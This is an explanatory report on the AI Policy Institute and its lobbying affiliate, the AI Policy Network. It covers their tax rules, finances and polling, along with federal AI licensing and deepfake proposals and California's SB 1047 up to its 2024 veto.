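# The AI Policy Institute's Advocacy in Congress and the States

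## What the AI Policy Institute is and which body does its lobbying

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American non-profit that polls voters about artificial intelligence and uses the results to argue for rules on the most capable AI systems. Daniel Colson, who earlier co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, set it up in 2023 and still runs it. He also runs a second non-profit, the AI Policy Network (AIPN), which lobbies Congress. The two share several senior staff but raise money separately, and US tax law limits AIPI's lobbying far more tightly than AIPN's.

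The AI Policy Institute's September 2024 press release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, ends with Colson's case for founding AIPI. Colson argued that most people in the AI world were either academics or had a stake in advancing the technology, and that no organisation both measured public opinion and recommended legislation. He said large majorities of voters wanted AI to slow down, which gave politicians a reason to act, but that voters still cared more about other topics. He expected regular polling to keep lawmakers aware of public opinion and establish AIPI as an expert they would want to hear from. His priority was preventing catastrophe, including human extinction, rather than protecting jobs.

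A few terms come up in nearly every bill that AIPI or AIPN has taken an interest in. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and bills often define it by the computing power or money used to train it. Licensing means that a developer needs government permission before building or releasing certain models. Liability is a developer's legal responsibility for harm that its model causes or enables, so unlike licensing, it applies after the harm has occurred. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025, for example, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on new state AI rules, but the Senate dropped the moratorium after opposition from both parties (Fortune, 2025). Both bodies also often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence,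 which would far exceed them.

### Two bodies, one director

AIPI is a 501(c)(3), the tax category for charities and educational bodies. An organisation qualifies only if "no substantial part" of its activities consists of trying to influence legislation, according to the statute as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. AIPN is a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation. The IRS, the federal tax agency, allows these organisations to lobby as their primary activity, as long as the legislation is relevant to their purposes.

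Jeff Starr handles operations and fundraising for both the AI Policy Institute and the AI Policy Network (AIPN). *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, Starr's 2025 appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, lists AIPN's team. Four of the people on that list are also on the team list in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 appeal on the same site.

| | Post at AIPN (2025) | Post at AIPI (2026) |
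|---|---|---|
| Daniel Colson | Executive Director | Executive Director |
| Mark Beall | President of Government Affairs | President |
| Daniel Eth | Senior Research Fellow and Director of Content | Director of Strategy |
| Jeff Starr | Chief Operating Officer and Director of Development | Chief Operating Officer and Director of Development |

The lists come from different years, so they alone don't prove that everyone held both posts at once. Starr clearly did, since he was signing AIPN's lobbying reports in 2026. AIPI's list also has people who were not on AIPN's, including Peter Wildeford, the head of policy, who previously co-founded another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

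This overlap makes some work hard to attribute to one body. Starr's appeal for AIPN cites a briefing on superintelligence that Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, gave to the House Democratic Caucus. AIPI's appeal counts Beall's testimony to Congress among AIPI's own results. Starr also says that AIPI was "providing support" for AIPN's efforts but does not specify whether that meant money, staff time or polling. The form of support could matter for tax, because the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) refer to special rules under which certain transfers count as lobbying expenditure.

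AIPN is the younger of the two. The earliest firm date for it is 15 April 2025, when Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* for AIPN took effect. Skyline, a Washington lobbying firm, described its client as a "non-profit social welfare organization" with an address in Dover, Delaware. AIPN's registration to lobby in its own name took effect the same day. These registrations date the lobbying, not the creation of the company, so AIPN could be some months older. Starr's appeal mentions more than two dozen private events with members of Congress "over the past year", and some of these may well have taken place before April, under AIPN's name or otherwise.

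### The money

AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, about three and a half times as much. At the time of its 2026 appeal, it held roughly $1.8 million and still needed a little over $2 million. Around 55% of the budget is for core staff, and about a quarter, or close to $1 million, is for polling, research and events.

AIPI's main named funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks to humanity. AIPI said it had received about $2.3 million from the fund over the previous twelve months and named two grants, of $200,000 and $1.435 million. These total $1.635 million, so either the larger figure includes other money, such as the individual donations AIPI mentions in the same sentence, or the list of grants is incomplete.

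AIPN needed $1.17 million for 2025. When Starr wrote his appeal, it had received $629,000 and pledges for another $125,000, all from individual donors. He asked Manifund's users for $100,000, and one donor, Jesse Richardson, gave all of it. About 65% of the money was for core staff and 20% for outside lobbying firms. If AIPN raised what it needed, the two bodies were about the same size in 2025.

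### What counts as lobbying

Under the IRS's general rule, an organisation lobbies when it contacts legislators or their staff to propose, support or oppose legislation, urges the public to do so, or advocates adopting or rejecting legislation. Legislation covers action by Congress, state legislatures and local councils, as well as ballot measures. It does not cover executive agencies' decisions, so asking a federal department to test AI models under its existing powers would not be lobbying under this rule.

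The federal tax regulations give more exact definitions for charities that opt into a fixed spending cap (eCFR, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*). A message to a legislator is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. "Specific legislation" includes bills already before a legislature and any concrete proposal that the organisation supports or opposes. A paper on the dangers of advanced AI that took no position on any bill or proposal would not be direct lobbying, even if AIPI gave it to a senator. A draft licensing bill that AIPI wrote and recommended to the senator probably would be, unless one of the exceptions applied. Messages to the public count as grassroots lobbying only if they meet the same two conditions and also encourage people to act, for instance by giving a legislator's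 phone number.

The exceptions leave a research body a lot of room, and the most important one for AIPI covers nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Despite the word "nonpartisan", an organization may argue for a position in this work as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. In one example in the regulation, a study of a pesticide concludes that a pending Senate bill to ban it is much needed, and names the undecided senators. The study qualifies for the exception, but it would not if it ended by telling readers to write to those senators.

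Another exception covers technical advice that a legislative body or committee has requested in writing. Testimony given at a committee's written request can therefore fall outside the definition of lobbying, but when an organisation submits testimony against a bill on its own initiative, that is direct lobbying. The request has to come from the body or committee, so a letter from one senator's aide asking for more information is not enough.

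The regulation also covers research that is later used in a campaign, which matters when one body does the polling and a sister body does the lobbying. Later use cannot turn research into direct lobbying, so if AIPN staff take an AIPI poll into a congressional office, this rule does not make the cost of the poll direct lobbying by AIPI. But when research that takes a view on a bill is later distributed with a call to contact legislators, the cost of producing it can count as grassroots lobbying if lobbying was its main purpose. The rule covers costs from the six months before that use, and one factor in judging the purpose is whether the later user is a related organisation.

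### A worked example of the spending cap

By default, the IRS judges a charity's lobbying by the "substantial part" test, which has no fixed threshold. It looks at all the circumstances, including money spent and the time of paid staff and volunteers. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year may lose its tax exemption. A charity can instead file Form 5768 and accept a cap on its lobbying spending under section 501(h) of the tax code. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula for the cap, which works in bands like an income tax.

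The illustrative calculation below assumes that AIPI chose the cap and that all of its spending was for its exempt purpose. The choice of the cap would appear in Part II-A of Schedule C to AIPI's annual tax return (Form 990).

| Band of spending | Share allowed for lobbying | 2025 spending: $1.12 million | 2026 budget: $3.87 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
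| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $12,000 | $50,000 |
| Above $1.5 million | 5% | $0 | $118,500 |
| Total cap | | $187,000 | $343,500 |

AIPI's budget more than tripled between the two years, but its lobbying cap would not quite double. The maximum cap for any charity is $1 million, which applies once its spending reaches $17 million. A charity that exceeded its cap by $100,000 would owe a tax of $25,000, and it would lose its exemption only if its lobbying spending over four years averaged more than 150% of the cap.

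For 2025, AIPN needed more than six times the $187,000 in the first column. Not all of the money it needed would have gone to lobbying, but if even a fifth had, AIPI would have exceeded the cap by doing the same work itself.

### How AIPI has described itself

AIPI has changed how it describes its role. The 2024 press text describes it as a think tank that Colson founded "to advocate for ethical oversight of AI", with a mission to channel public feeling, "pressure lawmakers to take action" and recommend legislation. A description of AIPI as a research and advocacy non-profit was still online in April 2026. Its current website describes AIPI as an "independent research organization" and uses "advocacy and lobbying non-profit" for AIPN, which Colson "separately" founded and directs.

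Other documents fall between these. The duties in an undated AI Policy Institute job advertisement, *Director of Policy*, include setting AIPI's "official public policy stances", drafting model legislation and briefing officials "in educational settings". The 2026 appeal describes educating federal lawmakers and "helping align political incentives" by showing elected officials what voters prefer. AIPI has not published a reason for the change in wording. The labels matter little for tax purposes, because the tests depend on what an organisation does and what each message contains.

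### Four kinds of evidence about a bill

An endorsement is an organisation's public statement that it supports a named bill. It is the best evidence of the organisation's position, but only on the text as it stood that day, because bills change in committee. AIPI's tax status does not prevent it from endorsing bills, but it would have to count the cost as lobbying where the definitions above apply.

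A statement of support is looser. A director might tell a reporter that a bill is a good start, or welcome a senator's framework that isn't yet a bill. Such remarks show sympathy with the aim but don't commit the organisation to the detailed provisions.

In AIPI's September 2024 survey on SB 1047, a California bill on safety rules for developers of large AI models, the bill's supporters came out ahead in three differently worded questions, but their margin ranged from 37 points to 15. Colson wrote the survey with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and it went to 1,018 likely voters in the state. After a summary of the bill and the main arguments on each side, 62% were in favour and 25% against. When a later question set out the opponents' case at more length, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When another named prominent people and groups on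 each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The press release describes the survey as a partnership between opposing sides of the debate, which implies that AIPI favoured the bill, but AIPI does not explicitly endorse the bill in the release.

Federal law requires those who lobby Congress to file reports called lobbying disclosures. AIPN's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Starr signed on 15 July, lists bills and topics, the chambers that AIPN lobbied and the names of its lobbyists. The form has no field for whether AIPN supported or opposed a bill. The AI Incident Reporting Act appears in the July filing but not in the *Lobbying Report* that Starr signed on 20 April, so AIPN probably began lobbying on it in the spring. In his 2025 appeal, Starr wrote that AIPN lobbies for transparency requirements and data-centre security, so it probably supports bills of that type, though this doesn't prove that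 it supports any particular one.

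## 2023 and 2024 in Washington: licensing, a federal AI agency and deepfakes

AIPI launched on 9 August 2023 with a poll that it had shared only with Axios in advance. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) led with the finding that majorities of voters in both parties worried about AI and wanted federal regulation. YouGov had surveyed 1,001 voters in July. They favoured a federal agency to regulate AI by 56% to 14%, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate it. Slowing AI development was the preference of 72%, while 8% preferred speeding it up.

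The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) made news twice with the same survey. In its launch press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI promised to publish voters' reactions to various policy proposals two days later.

### From the press to Capitol Hill

The publicity firm Slingshot managed the launch, and its own account, *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*, is the main source for what followed. Slingshot regularly pitched AIPI's polls as exclusives to widely read technology and politics publications. TIME had one such exclusive in mid-2024. The firm also responded to news with statements and polling data to get AIPI into that day's coverage. Slingshot says the coverage created a "permission structure" for policymakers, meaning roughly that it made regulation safer to support. The firm also takes credit for attracting attention from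 numerous House and Senate offices and for face-to-face meetings with the people driving AI policy there.

Slingshot published this account to win clients, and it gives no dates and names no bills or members of Congress. The meetings are plausible, but Slingshot doesn't say what AIPI asked for in them or whether they influenced anyone in Congress. The press results Slingshot lists include Politico's "One think tank vs. 'god-like' AI" and the Daily Beast's "Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation".

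Lawfare published a version of a 2025 open letter, co-signed by seven state legislators, that credits AIPI with finding 82% support for a federal AI agency. AIPI's launch poll found 56% support for an agency, and its 82% figure was for distrust of technology executives. The letter may rely on a later survey, but a mix-up seems at least as likely. AIPI's current website has a similar oddity. It reports that voters prefer slowing AI down by 82% to 8%, while the launch result was 72% to 8%.

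### What AIPI asked for in its own name

AIPI's early requests to Congress were broad. In its launch release, it promised to analyse proposals by members of Congress, including those by Senators Chuck Schumer and Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Buck. It didn't say it supported any of them. It also promised to propose policies of its own and to advocate "guardrails and oversight" for AI and the development of superintelligence. Colson said policymakers could decide which AI experiments were worth the risks. In December 2023, he said in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* on European-style regulation that Americans wanted policymakers to put up "yield and stop signs".

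None of this commits AIPI to a particular mechanism. Colson came closest to discussing one in the TIME interview, soon after the Supreme Court limited federal agencies' freedom to apply broadly worded laws to new circumstances. He said that because Congress was slow, there was a lot of interest in delegating authority to "existing agencies or a new agency", and that the ruling made this harder. He was clearly sympathetic to giving regulators discretion, but he did not insist on a new body. AIPI is not known to have asked members of Congress for a licensing law in any memo or letter from 2023 or 2024.

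The polls were much more specific. The table below combines results from three AI Policy Institute releases: *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* (policy results from the July 2023 survey), *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* (September 2023) and *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* (March 2024).

| Policy that AIPI put to voters | Date of survey | For | Against |
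|---|---|---|---|
| A federal agency to regulate AI | July 2023 | 56% | 14% |
| A licence, safety evaluation and independent audit for advanced models | July 2023 | 64% | 13% |
| Proof that advanced models are safe before release | July 2023 | 65% | 11% |
| A government-created body to audit AI | September 2023 | 64% | 14% |
| Liability of AI companies for harm from their technology | September 2023 | 73% | 11% |
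| Developers' accountability for preventing harm, misuse and leaks | March 2024 | 69% | 6% |

The licensing question combined three requirements, so a voter who liked audits but had doubts about licences could still have said yes. The 64% support is good evidence that people wanted some check on advanced models, but weaker evidence that they wanted licensing in particular.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

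The most prominent licensing proposal of the period came from Blumenthal, a Democrat, and the Republican Josh Hawley, who together led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Their one-page framework for a bill, published on 8 September 2023, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

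Under the framework's separate liability provisions, the oversight body could act against companies whose models caused harm, and people could sue them directly. Congress would also clarify that Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI.

The senators left much to the eventual bill, including how capable a model would have to be before its developer needed a licence, and whether the developer would need it before training or only before release. CSET, a Georgetown University centre for research on technology and security, pointed out that licensing would first need definitions of safety, responsibility and harm. CSET's executive director had already told a House committee in June 2023, before AIPI launched, that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

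There is no known document in which AIPI backed the framework. Eleven days after the senators published it, AIPI released the September poll in the table, and several of the questions closely matched the framework's contents. Besides liability and auditing, AIPI asked about Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, which voters wanted to restrict by 73% to 9%. The framework called for similar limits on transfers of AI technology to China. But YouGov finished the interviews on 6 September, before the framework came out, and AIPI did not mention the framework in the release. The overlap suggests sympathy with the senators' approach, though these were also common topics in AI policy at the time.

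### The 2024 certification poll

The Senate's main effort on AI took a different approach. On 15 May 2024, a bipartisan working group led by Schumer, then majority leader, published a policy roadmap. The roadmap followed nine forums that drew on more than 150 experts (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). The 31-page document did not propose a comprehensive AI law (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024, *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*).

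AIPI surveyed 1,481 voters on the subject between 1 and 5 June and published the results in *New Poll*. It offered them four broad approaches to AI, ranging from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. One approach would mandate security standards and safety measures for the most advanced models. A company could release a new model only after a government oversight board had certified that it properly accounted for extreme risks, such as the use of AI to make bioweapons or launch cyberattacks. This approach, which is close to licensing, was preferred by 80% of voters, including 84% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans. Self-regulation, with prosecution of companies if their models were used for illegal activity, got 24%.

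Those two figures add up to 104% before counting the other two options, so voters must have been able to rank the options or pick more than one, although AIPI wrote that they had to choose. The 80% is therefore probably the share who put certification among their preferred approaches, and the share who liked it best could be much lower.

AIPI linked the poll to the roadmap in another question, which described the Senate's priorities and asked voters to rank them. Monitoring to keep AI out of adversaries' hands came first with 67%, followed by safety testing of powerful systems with 63%. Only 30% chose federal funding for research to keep the United States ahead. The percentages total more than 100, so they can't all be first choices, but the order gave AIPI an argument for putting mandatory testing ahead of research funding.

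That summer, Colson told TIME that the public preferred a "third way" between stopping AI and giving industry free rein. People may well lean towards the middle when the options range from a halt to no rules. But when AIPI asked voters in the March 2024 survey about a model that could make beautiful art but also child pornography, 63% said nobody should ever develop it, and only 32% chose the middle option of slow, regulated development.

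### Would licensing protect the largest firms?

Many critics of licensing fear regulatory capture, in which the dominant companies shape the rules for their own benefit. According to an explainer reposted by Low (2023), the leading voices for this view in Washington are probably the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Testing programmes, audits and lawyers cost much the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a licence is a bigger burden for a newcomer than for OpenAI.

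Open models make the problem harder. Their developers publish the models' parameters so that anyone can run and modify them, and can do little afterwards to monitor use or recall a model. These developers would struggle to report incidents reliably and might be liable for what strangers did with their models. Yet TIME noted that some technologists see open models as a check on the monopoly power of the biggest firms. A licensing rule that drove out open models would weaken that check.

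Blumenthal and Hawley partly addressed this concern by proposing strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff, which would make it harder for companies to influence the regulator through job offers. These rules would not reduce compliance costs. A high threshold would help more, since few small firms train models comparable to GPT-4, but the framework's category of high-risk uses would still cover many companies besides the frontier developers.

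AIPI does not seem to have directly answered the point about large firms. Its nearest reply on open models was a poll released on 13 September 2023, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, which reported two-to-one opposition to open-sourcing powerful models. In a poll AIPI released six days later, 65% of voters gave priority to keeping AI away from bad actors, while 22% gave priority to providing its benefits to everyone. AIPI evidently saw open release mainly as a misuse risk, which is a serious argument but does not address the concern about competition. The 13 September poll also found that 66% of voters wanted AI companies to reserve a board seat for government regulators, an idea that could bring regulators and the established firms closer together.

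On its current website, AIPI gives safety evaluation before deployment and oversight of computing infrastructure as examples of governance but does not call for licensing or a new agency.

### Deepfakes

AIPI asked about deepfakes in several of its early polls. In July 2023, 76% of voters wanted AI-generated images to contain proof of their origin, and in September, 77% wanted political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. In December, AIPI asked who should be responsible when people use Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, to make fake pornographic images of real people. A majority, 53%, would hold Stability AI liable, while 26% would hold only the individual users responsible.

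In March 2024, AIPI asked voters how they would react if a damaging recording appeared and the person in it denied it was real. If the recording seemed to capture Joe Biden's voice accepting a bribe, 65% said they would be more inclined to believe that AI had produced it. The figure was 58% for Donald Trump and 76% for a video of Taylor Swift insulting her fans. AIPI presented the poll as a test of whether people believe deepfakes, but the results are at least as worrying for genuine recordings, which a guilty politician could now dismiss as fake.

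The clearest link between AIPI and a particular deepfake proposal is in New York. In February 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed making it a crime to disseminate fabricated photographs, video or audio, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). She also proposed a right to sue over manipulated images and required disclosure of AI in political communications within 60 days of an election. Slingshot lists a Spectrum News NY1 story about the proposal among its press results for AIPI, so AIPI presumably supplied a comment or a polling figure. Axios, which got its details from the governor's office, did not mention AIPI. MultiState's *New York* (2024) reports that the state's 2024 budget law included a right to sue over sexual deepfakes and a ban on political deepfakes without a disclaimer. There is no evidence that AIPI influenced either provision.

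At the federal level, four bills matter most:

- The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the perpetrators.
- The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice.
- The NO FAKES Act would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised digital copies.
- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates.

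No known primary document shows AIPI endorsing any of these bills. Other groups ran the public campaign for TAKE IT DOWN and DEFIANCE. In December 2024, Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy non-profit, led more than 30 organisations in a letter urging House leaders to pass both bills. Encode (2024) named eight of the other signatories, and AIPI was not among them. *Coalition Pushes Congress to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes*, ARI's announcement by MacKenzie, does not mention AIPI either. Both bills had passed the Senate in 2024, but only TAKE IT DOWN became law, signed by President Trump in May 2025. Axios (2025) reported the next day that sponsors would soon reintroduce DEFIANCE. NO FAKES was still a bill in May 2026, when its sponsors introduced a revised version (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean,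 Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*).

AIPI's priorities may explain its absence. From the start it had said it would concentrate on preventing catastrophe, and an experienced coalition of victims' and children's groups was already campaigning against sexual deepfakes.

### Polling in battleground seats

The early surveys used national samples, which members of Congress can easily dismiss as irrelevant to their own voters. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) instead covers ten toss-up House districts, surveyed from 17 to 21 January, and eight states with competitive Senate races, surveyed from 2 to 8 February. The districts included New York's 17th, Pennsylvania's 7th and Colorado's 8th, and the states included Maine, Georgia and Alaska.

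In the House districts, 81% of voters wanted regulatory guardrails on AI and 8% wanted no regulation. In the Senate states, the figures were 81% and 6%. AIPI published combined results for each group of seats, with a margin of error of 2.4 points for the districts. If it divided the 2,830 House respondents evenly, each district had about 283 and a margin of nearly eight points. That would be precise enough to show representatives a majority this large in their own district, but not to settle a close question about a particular bill.

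The release quotes Mark Beall, under his AIPN title of President of Government Affairs, on a poll AIPI conducted. He concluded that "we need AI legislation now" but did not name a bill.

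## State laws from 2024 to 2026: California's SB 1047 and federal preemption

Between July and September 2024, AIPI polled Californians three times on SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced to reduce the risk of catastrophes involving frontier models. Reducing that risk was also AIPI's priority.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered versions of these models that another developer had spent more than $10 million adapting. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage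 from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model carried out with little human supervision.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

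SB 1047 let developers judge the risk themselves and did not require a license or other state permission to release a model. The bill did call for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts in safety, weapons and cybersecurity. But the board's main job would have been to approve regulations from the state's Government Operations Agency, such as updates to the computing threshold.

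### How the liability rule worked

The Attorney General could sue a developer for violating the act. The developer faced a civil penalty only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The Attorney General could also seek damages, and could ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred.

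Many cases would have depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". The bill listed four considerations, none decisive by itself: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols for similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

Suppose a developer spent $200 million on computing power for a model that later gave criminals precise instructions for a cyberattack, causing $600 million of damage to a power grid. To hold the developer liable under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to show a violation, for instance that the developer skipped tests its rivals routinely ran. The attack alone would not have been enough. The penalty could then have reached $20 million, which is small next to the damage, so the prospect of paying damages would have been the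 larger deterrent.

### Anthropic's proposed changes

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 gave the state more power. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. Anthropic objected most to the state setting standards for safety plans and suing over them before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

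Anthropic wanted companies to write and publish their own plans, and the state to enforce honesty about them. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent a terrorist from using its product in an attack, but an AI developer can train its model not to help.

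This approach relies on deterrence, which works less well when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. It also does nothing for the victims of a first catastrophe. Those are the main reasons to want enforceable standards in advance, even imperfect ones.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | The bill as passed in August |
|---|---|
| No enforcement before harm, except over missing plans, false statements or imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions possible earlier |
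| Quality of the safety plan to count in judging reasonable care | Included |
| No Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator | No division, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| No rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models | No such rules |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | Checks stayed in |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |
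| Whistleblower protection for direct employees only | Contractors included |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between its own version and the original. The company thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation", while some other advocates thought the amendments had weakened it.

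### AIPI's three California polls

| Dates in 2024 | Sample | Margin of error | Support | Oppose | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 1,000 voters | 5.2 points | 59% | 20% | 39 points |
| 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | 4.9 points | 65% | 25% | 40 points |
| 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | 3.5 points | 62% | 25% | 37 points |

The July question in the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". The institute told voters that supporters mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons. It said opponents argued that the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape and drive companies out of California, that its supporters were "fear mongering", and that small and open-source developers might suffer most.

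AIPI announced the results in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. It emphasised that 64% of tech workers were in favour and that 52% of voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill, against 14% who wanted a veto. AIPI was careless about party differences. It described support as "even higher" among Democrats and independents, but support among independents was 51%, lower than the overall figure. It also left out the 44% to 33% result among Republicans.

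In August, AIPI polled voters on Anthropic's proposals. It found that 69% preferred enforcing safety standards before harm occurred, while 17% preferred holding companies liable only after a catastrophe. Voters favored broad whistleblower protections over narrow ones by the same margin, and 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, while 16% wanted to remove it. AIPI described Anthropic as lobbying against the bill, although the company had offered to support it if legislators made all its changes. The enforcement question also simplified Anthropic's proposal, which allowed some enforcement before harm occurred. Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division the following week.

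The September question was more detailed, describing the bill as involving safety protocols, audits, certification of compliance, a new state board and civil suits by the Attorney General. It then gave the opponents' case, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, followed by the supporters' case about dangerous uses.

### The dispute over the wording

Critics said the wording of AIPI's earlier polls favoured the bill. AIPI acknowledged the criticism in September without naming the critics. The criticism had some merit for the July question, because few people would object to liability for a company that failed to take appropriate precautions, and the opponents' case included an accusation against the other side. But the question also included several of the opponents' practical objections and mentioned the effect on small developers.

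Polling by the bill's opponents was also criticized. A California Chamber of Commerce poll in August found 28% support and 46% opposition after telling voters that burdensome rules might drive companies and jobs out of the state. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased". The bill was 39 points ahead in one poll and 18 points behind in another, so many voters probably had no settled view of it.

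Colson responded to the criticism by writing the September poll with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. On their first question, support led opposition by 37 points, close to the leads of 39 and 40 points in AIPI's own polls. This is good evidence that AIPI's wording had not created the majority. However, legislators had changed the bill between polls, so the polls measured support for different versions.

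The bill did worse on the poll's other questions. Its lead shrank to 26 points after longer arguments from both sides, which included the claims that legislation should focus on current harms and that the federal government should handle long-term risks. It fell to 15 points in the third question, which listed prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk, and critics, including Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Support fell by 14 points from the first question to the last, and opposition rose by eight.

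Between the second and third questions, the bill's lead fell from 37 points to 18 among Democrats, but only from 11 to nine among Republicans. Pelosi and Breed are both Democrats, so some Democratic voters may have taken their cue from them.

The bill's supporters could fairly claim a lead however Colson and Ball worded the question. Even the smallest lead, 15 points, is well outside the sampling error, which is about six points for a lead of this kind. But the poll doesn't show how much of the decline came from the arguments and names. The first question was whether people supported the bill, while the later ones were about which side they agreed with more. If the same people answered all three in order, the earlier material could also have affected their answers. The poll also didn't measure how much voters cared about the bill, which would matter more to a governor deciding whether to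 sign it.

Ball's influence also shows in a question about the trade-off between safety and competition. The AI Policy Institute reported that 54% of respondents worried more about bad actors using AI, while 31% worried more about power concentrating in big technology companies and closed models.

### Did AIPI endorse the bill?

No known document records a formal endorsement of SB 1047 by AIPI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, does not list AIPI among the bill's supporters, and neither does the June list from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Both lists came out before AIPI's first poll on the bill, so they don't rule out a later letter of support. AIPN's earliest known lobbying registration dates from April 2025, after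 the campaign ended.

AIPI had links with the bill's supporters. Its earlier release, *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, profiles Encode Justice, the youth group that later co-sponsored SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised the July results. That institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, was on the April list of supporters.

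Colson came closest to endorsing SB 1047 in August, when he said that voters opposed "Anthropic's attempts to water it down" and told policymakers to take note of a "public mandate" for the version that technology companies had not changed. This was effectively a statement of support, and it was clearer than anything AIPI is known to have published on the federal bills of the period.

The polls may also have helped the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a release from his office, cited repeated polls showing bipartisan support and added that tech workers were even more likely to be in favour. The release names no pollster, but AIPI's July poll had found the same preference among tech workers. The gap between tech workers and all voters in that poll was five points, too small to be reliable given its margin of error of 5.2 points.

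### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, two weeks after the joint poll. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he cited concerns about which models the bill covered. He then set up a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations.

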